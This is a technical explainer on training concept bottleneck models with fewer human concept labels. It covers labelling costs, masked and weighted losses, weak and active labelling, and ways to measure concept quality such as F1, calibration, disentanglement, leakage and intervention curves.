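# Training concept bottleneck models with fewer human concept labels

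## Concept bottleneck models and the cost of their labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of human-named concepts from an input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM might estimate whether the wing is red and whether the beak is curved, then predict the species from these and similar estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and gave it its current name and standard form. Researchers had built similar models for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate.

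The design is attractive because a person can read the intermediate concepts and correct them. Replacing a predicted concept with its correct value while the model is in use is called an intervention. For example, if the model predicts a brown wing when the wing is black, a birdwatcher can enter the right colour and the model recomputes the species. In a second test by Koh and colleagues, on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, correcting two concepts per image cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

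An ordinary bird classifier learns from photographs and species names, but a CBM also needs someone to judge whether each concept is present in every photograph. Much of the research on these models now concerns how to train them with fewer of these concept labels.

### How the model works

Let x be the photograph, y its species, and c₁ to cₖ the k concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The species is the task label, the final answer the model should give. A CBM consists of two maps. The first, g, maps the input to the concepts and is usually a pretrained image network with a layer resized to k outputs. The second, f, maps the concepts to the task label, and for the birds Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer. The prediction is f(g(x)). Since f never receives the photograph, all the information the model uses to predict the species must pass through k numbers, which is the bottleneck.

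Training both maps together means minimising, over all training examples, the loss

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term measures the error on the species. The second adds up the errors on the concepts, and the weight λ sets how much they count relative to the species error. For yes-or-no concepts, each error is a cross-entropy, −[cⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)], where pⱼ is the predicted probability that concept j is present. It is close to zero when pⱼ is close to the correct label cⱼ, and it grows without limit as pⱼ approaches the wrong label.

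Koh and colleagues compared this joint training with two alternatives. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g separately learns to predict them, and the two maps are combined only at test time. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training did best of the three on the birds, with a species error of 19.9% against about 24% for either alternative. A comparable network trained without concepts had an error of 17.5%. However, joint training lets the task change the concepts. When λ was too small on the knee X-rays, the predicted concepts matched their labels less closely, and replacing them with the correct values made the grades slightly less accurate.

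A list of yes-or-no concepts may not hold enough information to determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Concept Embedding Models* by representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Their concept embedding model (CEM) produces two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a scoring function turns the pair into a probability p. The species predictor receives the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. The loss is still a task term plus a weighted cross-entropy on the probabilities. To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training makes such corrections at random so that the model learns to respond to them.

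The vectors carry more information than the probabilities, which makes them both useful and risky. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a CEM's species predictions cannot be reconstructed from the concept probabilities it displays, because the missing information is in the vectors. A CEM therefore predicts "from its concepts" in a looser sense than a plain CBM does.

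### The table to be filled

The concept labels a CBM needs form a table with examples as rows and concepts as columns. Each cell holds one concept label, a judgement of whether the concept is present in the example. Standard training assumes that every cell is filled.

The table for birds is large, but the judgements are fairly easy. The usual dataset, CUB, comes from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues, and has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered 28 questions about each photograph. These expand into 312 yes-or-no attributes, or about 3.7 million cells in total. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes, which still leaves 1.3 million cells. Workers answered fewer questions than there are cells, because one answer can fill several columns, such as the 15 for belly colour.

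Workers get even some of these easy judgements wrong. Each CUB cell records the judgement of one crowdworker with no particular knowledge of birds, and what one worker calls a red belly another calls rufous. Sometimes the photograph doesn't show the feature, for example because a branch hides the tail. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) had 89 crowdworkers each answer all 28 questions again for two birds, this time with probabilities. Most workers gave reasonable probabilities, but a few were badly miscalibrated, and manual checks also found plain errors.

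Medical concept labels are harder to collect because few people are qualified to assign them. The knee data used by Koh and colleagues covers 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, with findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Two radiologists graded the overall severity and the joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but a single reader judged each of the other findings. Most of those findings were never assessed in patients whose knees stayed below a severity threshold. The researchers recorded the missing labels as zero, assuming that these patients did not have the findings. They also dropped 8 of the 18 findings because each was absent from at least 95% of the training examples, which left too few positive cases to learn from.

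Dermatology already has its own checklists and vocabulary, so the concepts don't have to be invented, but someone still has to label the images with them. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 3,886 skin images labelled with 48 clinical terms, including "plaque", "scale" and "erosion". One dermatologist with six years' experience labelled all of the images. Two others then labelled 956 of them independently and agreed with the first 94% of the time. Only 22 of the 48 terms were applied to at least 50 images in the larger of the collection's two parts.

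Three more datasets recur alongside CUB in experiments on concept labels:

- AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) describes 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces marked with visible attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made from it a task with 256 classes and only six concepts, too few to determine the class.
- Derm7pt contains 1,011 images of skin lesions, each marked on seven clinical criteria for melanoma.

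Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* because so few real datasets come with concept labels.

### What the labels cost

The most detailed accounts of cost come from neighbouring fields. Patterson and Hays (2016), in *COCO Attributes*, paid crowdworkers to mark 196 attributes on 20,112 objects in everyday photographs, with three workers for each judgement. This cost about $7,240, or 36 cents per object. Labelling the remaining 285,000 objects in their categories the same way would have cost $102,600.

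Most of that money would have paid for "no" answers, since an object had on average only 9 of the 196 attributes. Patterson and Hays therefore proposed asking only about the tenth of the attributes most likely to be present, at an estimated $26,712 for 265,000 objects, or 10 cents each. Asking 90% fewer questions would save only 72%, because the price per cell rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 cents. A worker who already has a page of tick-boxes open can fill in more cells with little extra effort, so anyone planning a labelling effort should estimate the cost of the task as the worker will see it, not just count cells.

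Crowd prices are also a poor guide to expert prices. Collins and colleagues paid their bird labellers $9 to $10 an hour, which is too little to hire a radiologist to read X-rays. In biomedical text, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that a domain expert took nearly six months to mark the concepts in 300 abstracts.

That work matched text to a formal biomedical vocabulary rather than training a CBM, and the six months may not have been full-time, but it gives a sense of the scale.

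Labeling concepts can take less work than these figures suggest. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to look at an image may need little extra time to note its findings. Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. On the knee X-rays, a CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. There was no such gain on the bird images, so the reduction is not guaranteed.

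### Why not leave the labels out

A network with a narrow middle layer trains well on species names alone, but then nothing ties the layer's units to anything a person would recognise. For example, one unit might register red wings and another curved beaks. If we replace them with their sum and difference and adjust f to undo the change, every prediction and the task loss stay the same, but neither unit now corresponds to a named concept. The same holds for any reversible mixing of the units, and the task labels give no reason to prefer the version a birdwatcher would choose. The concept term in the loss favours that version because it compares unit j with column j of the table.

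To test how much a network learns about concepts without that term, Koh and colleagues trained one only on species and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a known concept from the network's internal activity. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.77, against 0.92 for the concepts of a CBM. (F1 combines the share of predicted concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) The network had therefore learned a good deal about wings and beaks, but less than a CBM does, and not in a form that lets a person change one concept without affecting the rest. On the knee X-rays, the researchers also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts under constraints meant to keep them interpretable, and found that it did no better than the ordinary network.

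Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the choice as a spectrum. Learning concepts from the task alone needs no human labelling and scales easily, but it gives no control over what the concepts are and leaves users to work out what they mean. Label-free models are near that end of the spectrum. One example is *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects from a pool of concepts discovered without supervision. Even full labelling does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. Saralajew and colleagues warn that a score for "curved beak" may instead depend on cues to the species elsewhere in the picture.

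### Four ways to fill less of the table

The most drastic saving is to label classes instead of examples. An instance-level label belongs to a particular example and comes from looking at it. A class-level label is a judgement made once about a class and copied to all its examples. With 112 concepts, 200 species need 22,400 judgements where 11,788 photographs need 1.3 million. The copied labels are wrong wherever an individual differs from its kind or the relevant part is out of view, and on CUB the two sorts of label agree in only about 82% of cells. (CUB's own class-level labels saved nobody any work, since Koh and colleagues derived them by majority vote from the full table.)

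Another approach is to label only some of the rows or cells. The simplest way to handle the gaps is to skip them, so that the concept loss sums only over labelled cells. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does this with a table whose cells read "present", "absent" or "not annotated". Keeping the last two separate matters because entering a blank as "absent", as in the knee data, trains the model on a label that nobody checked. Alternatively, an algorithm can infer concept labels for the unlabelled examples, for instance by copying them from similar photographs, and then train on these pseudo-labels.

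A weak label is a cheap, unreliable concept label from a rule, a text or a pretrained model. An expert label comes from someone qualified to judge the concept, and serves as the reference for checking the others. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gets its labels from a multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text, by showing it 25 images at a time in a grid. This is much cheaper than showing them one at a time, but slightly less accurate. Weak labels can cost far less than expert labels. The pipeline in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, for example, labelled more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150.

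Finally, researchers can choose which labels to collect. Active learning does this with an acquisition function, a score used to pick the next label to request. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts from 40 labelled examples and extends their labels to similar examples with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each value it predicts. It then requests labels for the concepts where its estimates are least certain. Picking concepts at random also gave competitive results, so a more complex score is not always worth using. Patterson and Hays instead asked about the attributes most likely to be present. They deliberately did not use a visual classifier to make the choice because they feared it would miss the most unusual-looking examples.

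## Measuring whether concepts survive with fewer labels

Anyone planning to use fewer labels needs to decide beforehand how to tell whether the concepts have got worse. Concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly, is a poor measure because most concepts are absent from most examples. The share of labels that are positive, called the base rate, is only 20% in CUB, according to *Concepts Worth Having*, so a program that always answers "absent" scores about 80%. In Derma, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, the base rate is 12%, and the same program scores 88%.

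### F1 and the area under the curve

Those base rates are averages, and a single concept can be much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test photographs show a red belly and a model makes the following predictions.

| | Model answers "present" | Model answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Red belly present (100) | 20 | 80 |
| Red belly absent (900) | 10 | 890 |

The model's accuracy is 91%, one point better than always answering "absent", but it misses 80 of the 100 red bellies. These misses lower its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of "present" answers that are right, here 20/30 or 0.67. Recall R is the share of red bellies that the model finds, here 20/100 or 0.20. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.31.

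Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent". The F1 for "absent" is 0.95 here, so the macro F1 is 0.63. A model that always answered "absent" would get a macro F1 of 0.47, which makes it look as if it half works, even though its F1 for "present" would be 0. Published F1 scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing which version the researchers used. *Concepts Worth Having* computes macro F1 for each concept and then averages over the concepts.

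F1 also depends on the cut-off above which a probability counts as "present", usually 0.5. If the model gave most of the missed red bellies 0.4 and nearly everything else 0.1, a lower cut-off would recover them without retraining. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low F1 with a high AUC suggests a badly placed cut-off, but if both are low, the model has not learned the concept.

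AUC can still overstate how well a model detects very rare concepts. A detector that finds 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives has a high AUC. But if only 1% of the photographs show the concept, about six in seven of its "present" predictions are wrong.

### Calibration

A concept score of 0.9 should mean that the concept is present in about nine out of ten such cases. The usual way to measure the departure from this is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins. The result depends on how one draws the bins. *Concepts Worth Having* avoids them by sorting the n predictions by score and keeping a running total,

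Cₘ = (1/n) · Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ (rⱼ − sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the predicted probability and rⱼ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The error is the distance between the highest and lowest values that the total reaches.

Calibration error can reveal a failure that accuracy, F1 and AUC miss. A model that gives 0.55 to every photograph with the concept and 0.45 to every photograph without it is perfect on all three. But its answers all appear equally uncertain, so a person reading the scores can't tell which ones to check. Conversely, a model that gives every photograph the concept's base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish photographs with the concept from those without it.

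More concept labels do not necessarily improve calibration. In *Concepts Worth Having*, a plain CBM trained on all of CUB's concept labels had an AUC of 0.97 and a calibration error of 0.32. With concept labels on 7% of the training images, the AUC fell to 0.84 but the calibration error stayed at 0.32. The researchers weighted the training loss to compensate for rare concepts, which tends to push probabilities up and may account for some of this error.

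### Disentanglement

A score for "red wing" may also encode whether the beak is curved. This doesn't lower accuracy as long as the two features occur together in the test photographs, but the score is unreliable for a bird that has only one of them. The DCI framework's disentanglement score measures this mixing.

The calculation starts by training a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict each true concept j from all the predicted concept scores. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of score i in predicting concept j, measured by how often the trees split on it. Dividing by the total for score i gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The disentanglement of score i is then

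Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

where k is the number of concepts. Dᵢ is 1 if the score helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The model's DCI score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each score's total importance. Because the logarithm has base k, DCI scores from datasets with different numbers of concepts are not directly comparable. A score that serves two concepts equally gets 0.5 when there are four concepts and 0.85 when there are 112.

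Some mixing comes from the data, since bald men often have beards. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports an impurity score, which penalizes the model only for the difference between the importances Rᵢⱼ and those from a forest that uses the true concept labels as inputs.

The experiments in *Concepts Worth Having* show how differently these measures change when labels are scarce. The table compares a plain CBM trained with every concept label to one that had concept labels for only 340 images. Results are averaged over three runs. Shapes3d consists of computer-drawn scenes, each with a single object, and the CelebA task is to predict a person's gender from 39 other attributes.

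| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Task F1 | Concept macro F1 | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.69 → 0.63 | 0.86 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.37 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.37 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.56 | 0.28 → 0.15 |
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.99 → 0.63 |

With fewer concept labels, the task score fell by 3 to 6 points, while the concept F1 fell by 9 to 22 points and the DCI score halved on two of the four datasets. Looking only at the task score could therefore lead someone to underestimate the effect of the missing labels. On CUB, the species predictions also benefited from an image network that had already been fine-tuned on that dataset with one output per species.

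### Leakage

Leakage is information about the task label that reaches the prediction through concept values but isn't part of the concepts' meaning. For example, a model might give "red wing" a probability of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both values correctly count as "present", so accuracy and F1 are perfect, but the species predictor can use the difference to separate the two species.

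*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept has more mutual information with the task label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a predicted concept has more mutual information with another concept than the true concept does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both comparisons into scores that one can average over all concepts. However, mutual information is hard to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used for the estimate. Most of their tests were on synthetic data.

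Debole and colleagues use a more direct test. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. Then they train two simple classifiers to predict the task label, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept predictions, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Weakly correlated concepts should be of little use for predicting the task label, so if the predicted versions work better than the true ones, they contain extra information. The leakage score is the average advantage of the predicted versions over the true ones, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

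On CelebA, a CBM trained on human labels and one trained on answers from LLaVA, a vision-language model (VLM), both reached a task F1 of 0.95, but their concepts were very different. The CBM with human labels scored 0.41 for leakage and 0.74 for DCI, while the one with LLaVA's answers scored 0.99 and 0.39. A low leakage score doesn't guarantee good concepts either. On CUB, a CBM trained on image-text similarities scored 0.01 for leakage, better than the 0.10 of the CBM with human labels, but its DCI score was only 0.19, against 0.75. The test detects leakage only where predicted concepts are better than the true ones at predicting the task, and bad concepts can be too poor at predicting it to register.

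One check for leakage needs no concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues round each predicted concept probability to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so if task accuracy falls, the predictor was relying on something in the exact probabilities. They tried this on a synthetic task of telling two types of robot apart by their body parts. For a CBM trained on machine-made concept labels, replacing the uncertain concepts with their true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing. Rounding the predictions instead caused a similar drop, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

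### Intervention curves

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage can be useful when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Whether leakage harms a given model depends largely on whether corrections still work. An intervention curve tests this directly by plotting task accuracy against the number of concepts a person has corrected. If the curve is flat or falls, the predictor does not use the concepts the way their names suggest, even if the concept predictions are accurate.

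Corrections take a person's time, so Skirzyński and colleagues also compare the corrected model with an ordinary network that needs no corrections. In the robot task, a CBM trained on correct labels for all the relevant concepts scored 84.5% without corrections and 92.0% when every uncertain concept was corrected. The ordinary network scored 88%.

The middle of the curve matters as much as its ends. Another architecture in the same experiment, ECBM, started at 87.3%, fell to 85.0% after at most one correction per robot, and reached 91.0% only when all uncertain concepts were corrected. A user with time to correct one concept would have done better to leave the model alone. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

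η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the expected task loss after the correction and R(∅) the loss without any. A positive value means that the correction made things worse. They found more harm when the supervised concepts did not cover everything relevant to the task, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to save labels by dropping whole concepts. Training a model to do well when all its concepts are corrected did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They also prove that two proposed information-theoretic signs of harmless leakage can hold, one exactly and the other as closely as one likes, while a correction still does arbitrarily large damage. An information score is therefore no substitute for measuring the curve.

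The curve also depends on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, right 80% of the time on every concept, with a large language model that was right about equally often overall. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An average over concepts would not show this difference, so accuracy is worth reporting for each concept separately.

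### A test with a tenth of the labels

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) look inside the image network rather than at its outputs. They sort its filters, units that each respond to some visual pattern, into 16 groups whose members tend to respond to the same images. They then correlate each filter's activity with the true label of each concept and compute two measures of what they call concept integrity.

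Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group respond to the same concept. Each group is matched to the concept its filters correlate with most strongly on average. Each filter's score is its correlation with that concept divided by its highest correlation with any concept. Group coherence is the average of these scores within each group, then over the groups. Concept coverage measures whether the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. It is the share of those filters that belong to the concept's main group, averaged over concepts.

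Huang and colleagues compared a plain CBM, a CEM and their own LDCBM, a CBM with an extra loss term that encourages filters to form separate groups. They trained each on CUB with 100%, 20% and 10% of the concept labels. The coherence scores in the table come from the models trained with all the labels, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model | Group coherence | Concept accuracy at 100 / 20 / 10% of labels | Species accuracy at 100 / 20 / 10% of labels |
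|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 90.8 / 89.6 / 85.5 | 65.3 / 24.1 / 10.4 |
| CEM | 0.759 | 91.5 / 90.1 / 90.1 | 68.8 / 60.7 / 59.4 |
| LDCBM | 0.858 | 90.6 / 88.5 / 88.3 | 68.7 / 63.7 / 63.5 |

With a fifth of the labels, the plain CBM lost barely a point of concept accuracy but almost two thirds of its species accuracy. If always answering "absent" scores 80% on concepts, the fully labelled CBM beats that baseline by about 11 points, and the CBM with a tenth of the labels beats it by about 5.5, half as much.

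With 10% of the labels, LDCBM kept 92% of its species accuracy, the CEM 86% and the CBM 16%. The models rank in the same order on group coherence, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a small number of labels helps more when each group of filters already responds to a single concept. Concept coverage does not predict the order, since the CBM scored higher (0.409) than the CEM (0.172).

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from three models and one dataset, with only one training run per setting, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs. The coherence score also depends on the number of groups, rising from 0.858 to 0.985 for LDCBM when the researchers used 64 groups instead of 16. They acknowledge that high integrity may reflect shortcuts or concepts that happen to occur together. Leakage can also preserve species accuracy, particularly in a CEM, whose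 vectors hold more than the concept probabilities. The results for scarce labels don't include F1 or intervention curves, which would help rule this out.

The plain CBM's collapse is not typical either. In *Concepts Worth Having*, a plain CBM with concept labels on 7% of the images kept about nine tenths of its task F1 on CUB. That model started from a network already fine-tuned on the dataset, and its concept predictor was trained before its species predictor. Such differences in training can evidently matter more than labeling another few percent of the images.

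### Labels for checking

All of these measures except the rounding check need correct concept labels on examples that the model did not train on. For one concept with true accuracy p and n randomly chosen test labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between 84% and 96%, and a real drop from 90% to 85% could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 labels.

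Recall is harder to measure because it is computed only from the positive examples. At a base rate of 20%, 100 random photographs contain about 20 positives, so a true recall of 80% has a standard error of 9 points. At a base rate of 5%, they contain about five positives, which is too few for a useful estimate. One remedy is to oversample likely positives for the test set, but precision and accuracy then need reweighting to the original base rate.

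Labelling 100 test photographs for all 112 CUB concepts gives 11,200 concept labels. Average accuracy across the concepts is steadier than accuracy on any one concept, but by less than the number of labels suggests, because mistakes on the same photograph tend to occur together. The test labels should come from people qualified to judge the concepts. On the SkinCon images, dermatologists agreed with each other 94% of the time, so a model's measured accuracy above that level would mean little.

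Published label savings usually don't count the labels used for validation and testing. *Concepts Worth Having* counts 340 labelled training images on CUB, but it also used about 1,200 labelled validation images to choose training settings by concept F1, and another 5,800 to measure the results. Someone starting from an unlabelled collection would have to get those images labelled too, or evaluate on fewer images and accept less certain results.

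## How many labels a concept needs

A masked loss lets a model train on a partly filled concept table by skipping the blank cells. Let Ω be the set of pairs (i, j) for which someone has judged concept j in example i. The loss is

L_concept = −(1/|Ω|) · Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈Ω [cᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − cᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

If a photograph has labels only for "red wing" and "curved beak", only those two concepts enter the concept loss, but the photograph's species label still counts in the task loss. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the same idea to properties of proteins. It fills in missing property values with defaults, then cancels the resulting errors before they affect training.

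What the sum is divided by also matters. *Learning a Deep ConvNet for Multi-label Classification with Partial Labels* (Durand, Mehrasa and Mori, 2019) points this out for multi-label classification, the task of naming everything in an image, where the label table has the same shape. Dividing by the number of all categories makes the training signal shrink as labels go missing. In a jointly trained CBM with a tenth of the labels, this has the same effect as cutting the concept weight λ to a tenth, and if λ is too small, the model's concepts match their names less closely. Durand and colleagues therefore multiply each image's loss by a factor that rises as its share of known labels falls. In one version, every image counts equally, however few labels it has. Averaging over Ω instead gives every label equal weight, so an image with 100 labels counts 50 times as much as one with two.

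Durand and colleagues also found that a fixed number of labels helped more when spread over all the images than when used to label a few images completely. However, they limited the number of labels rather than the workers' time.

For rare concepts, researchers usually also give the positive examples more weight, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did on both CUB and CelebA. At a base rate of 2%, a weight of w = 49 makes the positives count as much as the negatives in total. But it also changes what the predicted probabilities mean. If the true probability is p, the weighted loss is lowest at

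q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

so a photograph with a 2% chance of showing the concept gets a score of 0.5. One can recover the original probability as p = q / (q + w(1 − q)). Reweighting doesn't add information, and if there are only two positives, the model still has only two photographs from which to learn what the concept looks like.

### Treating blanks as "absent"

Much of the early work on multi-label classification treated missing labels as negatives. This gives every image a label for every category, and most of the filled-in labels are correct because most categories are absent from most images. However, every mistake it introduces marks a category as absent from an image that shows it.

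Suppose labellers fill in a random 10% of the cells and the blanks become "absent". A photograph with an unmistakable red belly then has a 90% chance of carrying the wrong label, so a model that fits these labels perfectly will give "red belly" a probability of 0.1 for that photograph. The model may still rank the photographs correctly and have a good AUC, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it will never predict "present".

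Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification*, traced this effect to the gradient used in training. Let g be the score that the model converts into a probability σ(g). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to g is σ(g) − 1 when the label is "present" and σ(g) when it is "absent". Entering a present category as absent therefore adds 1 to the gradient, whatever the model predicts, which pushes the score down. Kim and colleagues compared heat maps from a model trained on complete labels with those from a model trained with missing labels entered as "absent". Both highlighted similar regions of the images, but the second model gave much lower scores to categories that were present. Multiplying the positive values in its heat maps by a constant improved its results without retraining, which suggests that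 it had learned to identify the relevant regions but scored present categories too low.

Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss*. In MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, 45,200 of the roughly 82,000 training images show a person. If only 1,000 of these were labeled "person" and every other image counted as a negative, the training set would have 44 wrong labels for every correct positive.

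Even so, masking missing labels isn't always better than entering them as "absent". When Ben-Baruch and colleagues deleted labels from MS-COCO at random, masking gave consistently better results, but entering missing labels as "absent" worked better when they kept the same number of positives and negatives for every category. This is probably because the equal quota preserves most of a rare category's positives, so few of its missing labels are wrongly entered as "absent", and the model gains tens of thousands of correct negatives.

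In real datasets, whether it is better to assume that unlabelled concepts are absent or to ignore the missing labels also varies. LVIS has 1,203 categories, most of them rare. Assuming absence there raised mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images for each category, from 74.5 to 77.8. But it lowered the score for "person", which is common but seldom labelled, from 99.8 to 97.2. In OpenImages, labellers had marked few of the many images containing common colours. The two methods had almost the same average score across categories, but ignoring missing labels scored two points higher when frequent categories were given more weight.

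Ben-Baruch and colleagues therefore decide separately for each blank whether to ignore it or treat it as "absent". They first train a temporary model with the masked loss and average its predictions to estimate how common each category is. They ignore a blank if the category is common or if the model being trained ranks the category among its highest-scoring for that image, and treat the rest as "absent". Together with a modified loss, this gave the best results on both datasets, including 99.8 for "person".

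Assuming that unlabelled concepts are absent is riskier for CBMs because their concepts tend to be more common. With a random 10% of the cells labelled, about 4% of the "absent" entries would be wrong at MS-COCO's base rate of 4%, but about 18% would be wrong at CUB's 20%. Some CBM researchers still do this. For example, the main experiments in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) set the target to zero for every concept that was not asked about during labelling. Masking is the safer default unless there is good reason to think a blank means "no".

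### Labels for a rare concept

The number of positives matters more than the total number of labels. If a concept has base rate π and someone labels n randomly chosen examples, the expected number of positives is nπ, and the chance of finding none is (1 − π)ⁿ. With 100 labels and a base rate of 2%, the expected number of positives is two, but there is a 13% chance of finding none and a 40% chance of finding at most one.

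At a base rate of π, getting 20 positives takes 20/π labels on average, or 1,000 when π is 2%. But exactly 1,000 labels will include fewer than 20 positives almost half the time. The last column of the table shows roughly how many labels give a 95% chance of at least 20 positives.

| Base rate | Average positives in 100 labels | Chance of none in 100 | Labels for 20 positives on average | Labels for a 95% chance of 20 |
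|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | almost 0 | 100 | 140 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% | 400 | 550 |
| 2% | 2 | 13% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Twenty positives is a modest target rather than a known threshold. Researchers who use SkinCon often keep only the terms that apply to at least 50 images, and finding 50 positives at a base rate of 2% would take 2,500 random labels on average. These figures apply to each concept separately. If a table had 112 concepts, each with a base rate of 2%, fully labelling 100 photographs would leave about 15 concepts with no positives.

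Twenty positives can also be less informative than they seem. If all 20 photographs of a crested head show the same species, the model can learn to recognise that species instead of the crest. Labellers can find positives with fewer labels by choosing images likely to show the concept instead of sampling at random.

### Fewer concepts or fewer labels per concept

A labelling plan can halve the number of concept labels by dropping half the concepts or by labelling each concept on half the examples. Dropping a concept removes it from the model, so users can't read or correct it. Labelling a concept on fewer examples keeps it in the model but makes its predictions less reliable.

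Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CUB's 112 concepts, with five subsets at each size. The concepts in each subset kept all their labels. Plain CBMs predicted species less accurately with fewer concepts, as one would expect when fewer numbers have to distinguish 200 species. Accuracy fell only slightly for CEMs and for hybrid CBMs, which add units without concept labels to the bottleneck. With 28 concepts, the CEM reached a species accuracy of 76.8%, against 77.1% with all 112, and predicted the 28 concepts with 95.5% accuracy.

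This shows that, with the extra information in its vectors, a CEM needs few concepts to recognise the species, but not that each concept needs few labels. The hybrid CBM did equally well with 28 concepts (77.2%), even though the same researchers found that it responds poorly to corrections.

They also tested whether the CEM had learned about the 84 concepts it wasn't trained on. Linear probes on its vectors predicted these concepts with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid model. Training the probes still required labels for all 84 concepts. The experiment also used Koh and colleagues' version of CUB, in which every bird of a species has the same concept labels. A representation that identifies the species therefore determines most of the remaining labels.

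The CEM that Huang and colleagues trained on all 112 concepts with 20% of the labels lost 8 points of species accuracy, whereas the CEM with a quarter of the concepts lost less than half a point. The two groups trained their models differently, so the comparison is only rough. Still, dropping concepts seems to reduce species accuracy only slightly, although that measure does not count the lost opportunities to inspect and correct the model.

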